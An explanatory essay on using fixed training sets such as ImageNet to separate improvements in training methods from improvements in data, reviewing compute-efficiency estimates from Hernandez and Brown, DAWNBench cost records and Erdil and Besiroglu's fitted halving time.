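# ImageNet and Other Fixed Training Sets as Controls for the Effect of Data on Algorithmic Progress

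## Why a constant training set helps to measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the improvement over time in methods for training models. Researchers usually express it as the reduction in computation needed to train a model that performs as well as an older one. In image recognition, they can track this reduction across many years on the same training data, the labelled photographs of ImageNet. In language modelling, by contrast, developers assemble new text for almost every model, and most published estimates of progress count better text and better methods together.

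### Compute saved at equal performance

The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute means the number of FLOP in a model's final training run, leaving out the trial runs that came before it. For image networks, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked it out as a product:

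training compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

A pass, or epoch, is one trip through the whole training set. AlexNet, the 2012 network used as the baseline for later ones, takes about 0.77 billion operations per image and made 90 passes over 1.28 million images, or roughly 9 × 10^16 operations in total. Adjusting the network's weights about triples that total, but it does so for every network, so the ratio between two networks stays the same. When the training set is constant, the number of images also cancels out of the ratio, so one network can take less computation to train than another only by using fewer operations per image or fewer passes.

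One way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold the score constant and compare how much compute each method needs to reach it. If a method from 2015 needs 10^19 FLOP to reach some accuracy and a method from 2018 needs 10^18, the newer one has a compute multiplier of 10. Most papers compare scores instead, which is simpler but has two problems that this approach avoids. Hernandez and Brown point out that gains in score are hard to add up, since a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, although both are five points. A better score may also be due more to extra compute than to a better algorithm.

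Efficiency gains can be used to calculate effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. This estimates how much compute someone would have needed with the old methods. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency rose 25-fold, for a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This part of their paper is speculative, as they acknowledged, because the 25-fold gain comes from small image networks, while the 300,000-fold growth comes from the largest training runs, which included game-playing systems.

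A trained model depends on compute, data and methods. Compute is easy to separate from the other two because it can be counted. "Measured algorithmic progress" is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, whatever caused it. Suppose this requirement falls ninefold in two years, with a better architecture contributing a factor of three and a cleaner corpus another factor of three. Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated in logarithms, and the data share is log 3 / log 9, or one half. But someone who sees only the finished models, their compute and their scores could just as well attribute the whole ninefold gain to the architecture or to the corpus.

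An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates uses the term "software progress" instead of "algorithmic progress" because it covers improvements in both algorithms and data. The essay says that most of the gain in language models probably comes from data. Every laboratory can learn of a new optimiser from one publication, but somebody has to build or buy a curated corpus. As a sign of how much developers now pay for data, the essay cites the revenue of Surge AI, a supplier of training data, at over $1 billion. Anyone forecasting how quickly one laboratory can catch up with another would therefore want to know whether the leader's gains came from algorithms or data.

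### Halving times and yearly factors

Some studies report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. Others report a yearly factor. If the halving time is *m* months, the requirement falls by a factor of 2^(t/m) in *t* months, and setting *t* to 12 gives

yearly factor = 2^(12/m)

A halving time of 16 months means that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, each year. A result that takes 100 units of compute today would take about 60 a year from now. A halving time of nine months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2.5. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so a factor of three gives 7.6 months and a factor of ten gives 3.6 months. If someone's actual compute budget stays flat, their effective compute doubles once per halving time.

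Modest differences between rates of progress matter a good deal because they compound. Over five years, the compute requirement falls 13-fold if it halves every 16 months and about 100-fold if it halves every 9 months.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Studies of algorithmic progress use a much smaller part of ImageNet, the classification set from an annual contest that began in 2010. The 2012 version of this set has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidate photographs through search engines and paid online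 workers to confirm what each one showed. They later checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

The contest organisers picked a subset of ImageNet and eventually kept it fixed while the rest of ImageNet continued to grow. They replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, the second time to add more dog breeds. The list stayed the same from 2012 on, so that year is the natural starting point for any comparison that relies on constant data.

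Entrants in the ImageNet contest never saw the labels of the test images. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score. Outside the contest, researchers mostly score their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) did so for most of their experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, and so did Hernandez and Brown. The test and validation images are separate from the training images, so a network cannot score well by memorising the photographs it trained on.

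The two standard scores are top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is among the model's five most probable guesses, so a model can still be counted correct when its first guess is a different object in the same photograph. Many papers give the error rate instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy.

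AlexNet turned computer vision towards deep learning. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image, and it has eight learned layers and 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. The team's entry won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features.

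AlexNet's winning error of 15.3% depended partly on extra data. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five such networks lowered it to 16.4%. The team reached 15.3% by averaging those five with two more networks first trained on the full 2011 ImageNet release, about 15 million images, which included images from outside the contest's training set. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by setting their threshold at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of a single re-implemented AlexNet trained only on the standard images.

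*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 errors as 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012 (with five networks), 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, and treats them as a fair proxy for the field's progress. They do show what was achievable, but they are a poor guide to efficiency because the networks grew as the errors shrank. For example, Simonyan and Zisserman's VGG came a close second in 2014 with an error of 7.3%. But when Hernandez and Brown trained VGG-11, a small version of VGG, it needed nearly 40% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. To measure algorithmic progress, one therefore has to hold performance constant as well as the training data.

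### A natural control

In older branches of computing, people could design the whole comparison. Hernandez and Brown report that Robert Bixby took 21 years of commercial software for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation problem, and ran successive releases on the same 1,892 problems and the same hardware. The software's speed doubled about every 13 months. The design is hard to fault because only the software changed between runs, though the choice of problems is open to question because Bixby ran a company that sold such software.

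ImageNet provides something weaker than a designed experiment, a natural control, in which one factor stayed constant without anyone planning it as a way to measure algorithmic progress. Researchers in 2019 trained on the same 1.28 million photographs as researchers in 2012 because everyone else did and because results on other images would have been hard to compare. Their results can therefore be used to calculate a fixed-data rate, meaning the rate of algorithmic progress measured among models that were all trained on the same data. Better data cannot explain any of that progress. The control covers only the data, and it holds only if everyone in the comparison keeps to the standard images, which the 2012 winners did not quite do.

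We can compare two language models six years apart. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced this dataset, WebText, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, it was around 40 gigabytes, and OpenAI built it by collecting pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of 3 or higher, then removing duplicates, Wikipedia and text in languages other than English.

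The 2025 model is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes an unusual amount of detail about its training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a main corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources including web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. The models went through this corpus about once. A further 100 billion tokens combined the best of that text with maths and code problems, general-knowledge questions and examples of following instructions. At roughly four characters per token, WebText holds about 10 billion tokens, so Olmo 3's main corpus is about 600 times larger.

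Differences in the size of training sets are easier to account for than differences in their quality, because training on more tokens takes more compute, which the FLOP count already includes. The FLOP count does not reflect filtering or the choice of sources, since a token of spam takes as much compute to train on as a token from a textbook. Developers now filter heavily. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, used a classifier to keep only the top 10% of a large pool of web pages and dropped code from GitHub repositories with fewer than two stars.

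Comparing OLMo 2 with Olmo 3 illustrates the problem. The largest model in each generation has 32 billion parameters, and the two have similar architectures and settings. They also trained on similar amounts of text in the main stage, about 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 and 5.5 trillion for Olmo 3. Yet *Olmo 3* reports that composite scores rose from 20.5 to 39.7 in coding and from 53.9 to 61.9 in mathematics, while scores on multiple-choice science questions barely changed (75.3 to 74.5). The new data mix targeted coding and mathematics, which suggests that the data produced those gains. But the developers also doubled the length of text that the model can process at once and changed how its attention layers work, so nobody can tell from the two models' scores how much each change contributed.

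Comparing progress on ImageNet with progress in language models might help show how much better data contributes. Hernandez and Brown found that, on constant data, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.68-fold a year. The central estimates for language models collected in Epoch AI's essay start at about 3-fold a year and go well above that. If this difference is real and methods improved equally fast in both fields, better text would explain it. But the two sets of estimates also differ in the years they cover, the amount of compute behind the models and the number of people working on the problem. Any of these could make the rates differ even if the training text had never improved.

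## Compute needed to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown made the first estimate of the fixed-data rate on ImageNet. They retrained most of the networks to find how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, because researchers usually publish only a network's accuracy at the end of training. A network from 2016 would have passed AlexNet's accuracy long before then, and researchers had little reason to record when.

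### Training the old networks again

The comparison covers AlexNet and 15 later architectures. For most of them, Hernandez and Brown used the example code and suggested settings from PyTorch, a neural network library. They used the same optimiser throughout, with batches of 256 images and 90 passes through the training set. They did very little tuning for individual architectures.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" used the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of its own AlexNet as the target and recorded how many passes through the training set every other network took to reach it. The most efficient was EfficientNet-b0, a small network from 2019. It uses 0.39 billion operations per image and reached the target in 4 passes through the 1.28 million training images, for a total of about 2 × 10^15 operations. AlexNet took about 9 × 10^16, which is 44 times as many when calculated from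 unrounded figures.

A 44-fold reduction between June 2012 and May 2019 is about five and a half halvings, or one every 15 or 16 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16. They note that Moore's law, the long-running trend for hardware costs to halve about every two years, would have given an 11-fold reduction over the same period.

The EfficientNet figure came from Mingxing Tan, one of the network's designers, rather than from the paper's own training runs. He ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up (the early stage of training, when the size of the weight adjustments gradually rises). The published figures are also given in whole passes through the training set, and EfficientNet needs only four, so one pass more or less would change the factor of 44 to 36 or 59. The trend does not depend on this network, however. ShuffleNet v2, from June 2018, needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet,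 which over six years also means a halving about every 16 months.

### Fewer passes and cheaper passes

Six networks, including AlexNet, at some point held the record for the least compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The table below shows how much of each network's saving came from fewer passes over the training set and how much from fewer operations per image. It combines Hernandez and Brown's measurements with the publication dates in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of such records. A factor below one means the network used more passes, or more operations per image, than AlexNet.

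| Network | Published | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Factor from fewer passes | Factor from fewer operations per image | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
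| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes over the training set that it matched AlexNet's accuracy with 4.3 times less compute overall. The ShuffleNets use very few operations per image but need more passes than GoogLeNet. EfficientNet-b0 uses more operations per image than ShuffleNet v2 but needed only a fifth as many passes. On a logarithmic scale, fewer passes account for about 82% of EfficientNet-b0's compute savings over AlexNet but only 47% of ShuffleNet v2's, so the split between savings from fewer passes and savings from fewer operations per image reflects the individual design more than the field.

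Progress was also less steady than a single halving time suggests. For two and a half years, no new model in this comparison needed less compute than GoogLeNet to match AlexNet, even though the ResNets appeared during that period and reached much higher final accuracies. ResNet-50, the best known of them, matched AlexNet in 8 passes, the same number as GoogLeNet, but it uses almost twice as many operations per image. It was larger than the task required, and when Hernandez and Brown shrank it, it needed 2.1 times less compute to reach the target.

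Hernandez and Brown call the saving in passes "data efficiency", meaning that a newer network learned more each time it processed an image. AlexNet processed 115 million images, counting repeats, before it reached 79.1% accuracy, while EfficientNet-b0 processed about 5 million. The name is slightly confusing because every network trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. "Data efficiency" could also mean needing fewer different photographs, which this experiment did not test.

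The reduction in passes therefore counts as progress in methods rather than data, because on ImageNet it can only come from the training recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser, schedule and other settings. This would be much harder to establish in language modelling. Developers often go through a corpus about once, so either a better method or better text would let them reach a given score with fewer tokens.

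As for which parts of the recipe mattered, Hernandez and Brown credit five changes:

- sparse structure, in which each unit connects to only some of the units in the layer before
- batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a standard range during training
- residual connections, which let signals bypass some layers
- architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs
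- choosing a network size that suits the target

They consider these changes relatively independent of the task, which would make them useful outside image recognition too. But the evidence for each change is uneven. They ran a few experiments and found, for example, that a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation failed to learn at all. For the rest, they relied largely on the papers that introduced each idea, whose writers had an incentive to emphasise what was new. They acknowledge that a proper attribution would remove one feature at a time while holding the size of the network constant.

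### How firm is the factor of 44?

The estimated gain depends heavily on when AlexNet stopped training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the remaining 28 passes added only 0.3 percentage points. If the original team had stopped at 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold. They measured AlexNet at the end of its training, when accuracy was barely rising, but measured the newer networks early in theirs, when accuracy was rising fast. They saw no simple way to correct for this.

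The learning-rate schedule had an even larger effect. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each adjustment. In the original schedule, it stayed constant for 30 passes and then dropped tenfold, which made accuracy jump. Under this schedule, many of the newer networks matched AlexNet at 31 passes, just after the drop. Hernandez and Brown then replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but did not meaningfully change final accuracy.

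If GoogLeNet were one of the networks that first matched AlexNet at 31 passes, its total compute would be only 1.1 times lower than AlexNet's, and nearly all of its 4.3-fold gain would be due to the new schedule. Under the same assumption, ShuffleNet v2's factor would fall proportionally less, from 25 to 16.

I think the smoothing is defensible, because a schedule is part of the training recipe and the stepped schedule clearly held the newer networks back early in training.

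 The choice still shows that the factor partly reflects how someone decides to train old networks today.

These problems affect the total more than the rate, because the gain built up over seven years. A 30-fold gain would still mean that the compute needed halved about every 17 months. If the smoothing had inflated the result by a factor of four, the true gain would be 11-fold and the halving time about 24 months, which is a gain of 1.4 times per year instead of 1.68. At 3 times per year, the compute needed to match AlexNet would have fallen more than 2,000-fold by 2019.

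The re-implemented AlexNet was also somewhat less accurate than the original. A single AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 81.8% in 2012, almost three points above the target. Part of this gap may exist because Hernandez and Brown scored each network on one central crop of each image, and not all of the original papers did.

To check their choice of target, OpenAI's researchers repeated the calculation for ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. A larger EfficientNet reached it with 10 times less compute, and they give a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the rate for AlexNet-level accuracy. But they describe the check as shallow, and its numbers do not agree well. A tenfold gain over the four years they list gives a halving time of 14 months, and the compute figures in OpenAI's list, 17 units for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet, imply a 23-fold gain. The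 check suggests that progress at the higher accuracy was no slower, but it cannot confirm the halving time to within a month.

### Reasons to think 44 is too low

Hernandez and Brown believe they underestimated progress. AlexNet was the only network in the comparison optimised for AlexNet's level of accuracy. The designers of later networks wanted higher accuracy at the end of training, so tuning those networks for the lower target would probably have cut their compute further. The gain from shrinking ResNet-50 supports this. The re-implemented AlexNet also probably started from better initial weights than the original, in which case the baseline already included a little of the progress they wanted to measure.

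They also mention that their measure omits lower-precision arithmetic and better use of graphics processors. Both make training cheaper, but a measure based on FLOP doesn't count them because they don't reduce the number of operations.

The most important argument in "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" is that the first system to achieve a new capability may represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more, because scaling up an older method to match it might have taken an enormous amount of compute. No system before AlexNet had reached its accuracy, for example. The paper does not try to measure AlexNet's gain, which came before the period in question anyway, but the argument also applies to later networks. ResNet-50 reached accuracies that AlexNet could not, and a comparison at AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy gives it no credit for that. The paper also reports faster gains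 in other fields, including a 61-fold gain in three years for machine translation, though from far fewer data points.

The method counts only the final training run, so the 44-fold gain excludes the compute used to search for EfficientNet's architecture. Including that compute would make the gain smaller.

### Training costs in dollars

The dollar cost of training fell much faster than the number of operations. The best records come from DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford researchers opened in November 2017. Entrants had to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and the organisers ranked them by training time and by cost (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*). *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) lists the best of the organisers' own starting entries at $1,112.64 in rented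 computing. The final table in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* has an entry at $12.60 from September 2018 and one at $7.43 from March 2020. The cost therefore fell 150-fold in less than two and a half years, halving about every four months.

Better architectures explain very little of it. The five cheapest entries in the final table all trained a ResNet-50, a design from 2015. Some of the other causes are visible in the early results:

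- **Software:** Google trained the same network on the same hardware 1.4 times faster after moving to a slightly newer version of its TensorFlow library, as Petrik reports.
- **Architecture:** Switching from ResNet-50 to AmoebaNet-D, which came from an architecture search, cut Google's cost by a further factor of only 1.19.
- **Software and training method together:** Stanford DAWN's standings from April 2018 include two ResNet-50 entries on the same type of rented Amazon machine. The January entry cost $358.22 and the April one $72.40.

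The April entry came from fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning. Its team started with small versions of the images and enlarged them during training, which saves operations. But the two entries also used different software, so the fivefold fall in cost cannot all be attributed to the method. The cost of a single run is also open to dispute. In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), fast.ai put the cost of its run at about a third of the official $72.40 and noted that the organisers had not used the actual cost.

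Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They attribute falling training costs mainly to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. By their figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which explains only a fourfold fall out of the 200-fold total. Better algorithms don't account for all of the rest. Hernandez and Brown also credit cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. Hardware use could improve a great deal, since Coleman and colleagues found that some leading entries underused the specialised circuits in their chips by as much as a factor of ten.

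FLOP have the opposite weakness, because a network can save operations without saving much money or energy. *Batching for Green AI* (2023) compared the energy that five networks needed to classify an image and found that ShuffleNet v2 used about as much as AlexNet, despite needing less than a fifth of the operations. The experiment did not cover training, but it gives reason to doubt that the 44-fold gain was a 44-fold saving in cost. FLOP are still the better unit for separating improvements in methods from improvements in hardware.

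Measuring progress by the time taken to reach a threshold could mislead if training times vary randomly between runs, or if people tune their networks to the images used for scoring. Coleman and colleagues checked both for DAWNBench. When they repeated the leading ImageNet entries, training times typically varied by 12% or less, far too little to explain a 44-fold gain. They also collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr, and the networks built for speed did about as well on them as a standard ResNet-50.

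### Has anyone measured the trend since 2019?

When Hernandez and Brown published their results, OpenAI promised to track efficiency records publicly and invited other researchers to submit new ones. Its rules banned images, captions and any other data from outside ImageNet, so new entries would have extended the fixed-data series. But the project ended almost immediately, with the last update to the list on 1 June 2020, and the most recent ImageNet entry is still EfficientNet from May 2019.

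DAWNBench stopped taking entries in March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that DAWNBench's organisers had helped create. MLPerf also timed training on ImageNet, but it fixed the network and the optimisation algorithm, so its results track hardware and software engineering and provide almost no evidence about better training methods. Two runs of ResNet-50 show how training time differs from compute. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports a run that took 134.6 minutes on one NVIDIA machine with eight graphics processors, and *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (2019) reports one that took 74.7 seconds on 2,048 processors. The second run was over 100 times faster but used more than twice as much total processor time.

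Even this series has ended. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, from an earlier round, includes ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a target accuracy of 75.9%. The round MLCommons (2025) announced in June 2025 introduced a test based on a language model with 405 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's list of the seven benchmarks in that round has no image classification. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that, after the following round, David Kanter of MLCommons said the community was concentrating on generative AI, partly at the expense of other applications.

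Researchers still publish training-efficiency results on fixed image sets, but they rarely compare methods across years. *NysAct* (2025), which introduces a new optimiser, reports how many passes through the training set and how many hours several optimisers need to bring a ResNet-50 to 72% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown wanted people to report this kind of figure, but the comparison is between optimisers on a network from 2015 and does not show how far the whole training recipe has improved.

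Speed records also continue on CIFAR-10, a much smaller fixed set of tiny images. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents modified an already fast recipe for reaching 96% accuracy, cutting the average training time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds, or about 5%. Part of the saving came from training for 42 passes over the data instead of 45, and part from skipping accuracy checks during the run, which doesn't make learning more efficient. A gain this small on a heavily optimised recipe is weak evidence about the pace of progress on ImageNet.

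The main later estimate for ImageNet comes from a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu, who fitted a statistical model to published results instead of retraining networks. Pilz and colleagues report that the study extended the analysis to 2022 and found a halving time of nine months, much shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found for 2012 to 2019. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites the study among estimates of algorithmic efficiency and finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in a model of AI-driven research. Nobody appears to have repeated Hernandez and Brown's experiment with networks published after May 2019, so their figure is not an estimate of the current rate.

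## Fits across many ImageNet models, with and without extra images

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated their nine-month halving time by fitting an equation to the published accuracy and training details of 124 ImageNet models. Some of these models were trained on images outside the standard training set, so the estimate is not strictly a fixed-data rate.

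### Accuracy as a product of two terms

The fit uses four numbers for each model: its top-1 accuracy, its year, its training compute and the number of images in its training set. Leaving out random error, the equation is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With the estimated values filled in,

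C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images. Their FLOP figure is about five times the 9 × 10^16 operations given earlier, mainly because it includes the computation used to adjust the weights and apparently counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%.

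Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. With unlimited compute, σ(C) reaches 1 and accuracy equals σ(D), which is 85.6% for a 2012 recipe on the standard images. With unlimited images but only AlexNet's compute, accuracy can reach at most 70.9%.

Each term also has its own yearly trend. The 0.159 in the first term measures compute-augmenting progress, meaning improvements in methods that have the same effect as more compute. The 0.019 in the second measures data-augmenting progress, meaning improvements that have the same effect as more examples. (This is unrelated to "data augmentation", the practice of cropping or recolouring training images.) The interval around 0.019 runs from −0.036 to 0.089, which includes zero, so the fit does not establish that there was any data-augmenting progress.

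The equation counts training images but has no term for their quality. If the images improved over the years, the yearly trends would include some of the benefit, which would look like better methods. This can happen only with models trained on extra images, because the rest all used the same 1.28 million photographs.

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset by Thompson and colleagues. They included at most three of the best models from each paper and left out re-implementations, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable. They also left out networks found by architecture search, which would rule out EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's comparison. Few papers report training compute, so most of the compute figures are estimates. Some are based on the architecture and the number of passes, and others on the training time, often assuming that the processors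 ran at 30% of their peak speed.

### From the fitted numbers to a halving time

Each year, better methods add 0.159 to C. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. The halving time is how long methods take to add as much as a doubling of compute would:

halving time = ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

The published halving time of 8.95 months is slightly longer than the point estimate because it is a mean over bootstrap samples. Erdil and Besiroglu drew 100 new datasets at random from their own data and repeated the fit on each, which gave a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The mean is higher partly because halving time is calculated by dividing by the yearly trend, so a few samples with a weak trend produce very long halving times.

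This interval is wide. In yearly factors, it runs from 1.4 to 10, with 2.5 at the mean, and it easily includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Tadepalli's simulations of AI-driven research draw on estimates of this kind. In them, AI progress never reaches a self-sustaining acceleration in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains, but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The paper also gives the rate of compute-augmenting progress as 100.96% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, the yearly trend divided by the coefficient on compute, so effective compute is multiplied by e^1.0096, or about 2.7, each year. If the figure were ordinary growth, effective compute would only double each year, and the halving time would be 12 months.

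The interval for this logarithmic rate is 24.6% to 215.18%, which converts to halving times of 34 to 3.9 months. The paper gives 25.4 and 3.55 months for what should be the same interval, probably because the two come from separate bootstrap runs. With only 100 samples, two or three extreme ones determine each end of a 95% interval, so the upper end of the halving time in particular could easily be several months off. A smaller inconsistency is that the parameter intervals are labeled 95% in the table and 90% in the text.

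Later work has often repeated the central estimate without a new fit. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* restates it as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) list a doubling time of nine months for computer vision from 2012 to 2022, and two years for programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. They warn that all such figures are coarse approximations averaged over a large class of problems.

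The equation assumes a constant rate of progress for the whole period, so the nine-month figure also does not mean that progress sped up after 2019, when Hernandez and Brown's series ends. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had few models, most of them from later years, and they explicitly warn against concluding from their results that the pace was constant.

### Models trained on images from outside ImageNet

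Extra-data models are scored on ImageNet's test images but trained partly on other images. Two examples in Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis are BiT-L, a very large ResNet, and ViT-H/14, a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Both trained on image sets far larger than ImageNet's standard 1.28 million photographs. ViT-H/14 used JFT, a private Google collection.

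Developers usually pretrain such a model on the large collection, then fine-tune it by continuing training on the standard ImageNet images. The benefit can be large. *Residual Feature-Reutilization Inception Network for Image Classification* (2024) compares results on CIFAR-100, a small set of tiny images in 100 classes. The best network trained without outside images gets 87.7% right, while ViT-H/14 with JFT gets 94.55%. The networks are very different, so the extra images don't account for the whole gap. The paper also includes results for one network, ViT-L/16, with two outside collections. It scores 93.9% after JFT and 93.25% after ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet.

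*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) lists two 2019 models that each need 1.4 billion operations to classify an image. EfficientNet-B1, trained on the standard ImageNet images, reaches 79.1% accuracy, and NoisyStudent-B1, trained with extra images, reaches 81.5%. By Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a 2019 recipe would need about 12 times more training compute to gain those 2.4 points without new images. Noisy Student also changed the training method, so this is an upper limit on what the extra images contributed.

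Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by how far the frontier moves over time, where the frontier is the best accuracy anyone has achieved with a given amount of compute by a given date. Extra images matter for any estimate that relies on this frontier. Desislavov and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of operations needed to classify one image, and found that models trained with extra data usually form the frontier. This number measures the compute needed to use a model, which extra training images do not affect.

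When the horizontal axis is training compute, extra images count toward it, because the model has to process them. They still help, because the same compute can go to new photographs instead of repeats. The compute used for AlexNet's 90 passes over ImageNet, for example, would be enough for a single pass over 115 million different photographs.

A fit of the fixed-data frontier therefore has to leave out models trained on extra data. Otherwise, as these models take over the frontier, gains from their extra images will be mistaken for better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation partly corrects for this by including the number of images. In replies to readers of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong post presenting the study, the researchers acknowledged two weaknesses in this correction. First, more than half of their models share the same training set, which makes the estimated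 effect of data "highly uncertain". Second, pretraining on a different collection is not equivalent to adding more ImageNet-like images. They tried adding a term for how well learning transfers between collections, but it worked no better than the simple count.

Sorting models by whether they used extra training data also takes care. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracks ImageNet accuracy in separate series with and without extra data. For top-5 accuracy, it puts the original AlexNet paper in the extra-data series, presumably because the winning entry used the larger ImageNet release. For top-1 accuracy, it gives two lists of papers, both headed "without extra training data". One of them includes Noisy Student, an extra-data model, so its heading is evidently a mistake. Copying that heading would put extra-data models into a fixed-data series.

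A short search found no published fit of ImageNet's training-compute frontier that excludes models trained on extra images, though one may exist. Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate includes such models, and so do the trend lines that Desislavov and colleagues fit. Repeating Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis on ImageNet-only models would not be hard, because they published their data and code. More than half of their 124 models would remain, several times as many as Hernandez and Brown had.

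### Shares for methods, compute and images

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the accuracy gain between pairs of well-known models came from methods, compute and images. The split depends on the order of the changes. By their equation, for example, 100 times more compute adds about 10 points of accuracy to a 2012 recipe on the standard images but only about 3 to a 2022 recipe. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory, and averaged the gain from each change over all six possible orders.

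The table gives their shares as percentages of the predicted gain in accuracy, and splits methods into compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress. ResNeXt-101 is a later variant of ResNet and, like ResNet-50, was trained on the standard images.

| From and to | Methods, compute-augmenting | Methods, data-augmenting | Methods, total | More compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 59.7 | 5.2 | 64.9 | 35.1 | none added |
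| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 64.7 | 5.9 | 70.6 | 29.3 | none added |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 35.9 | 4.9 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 12.1 |
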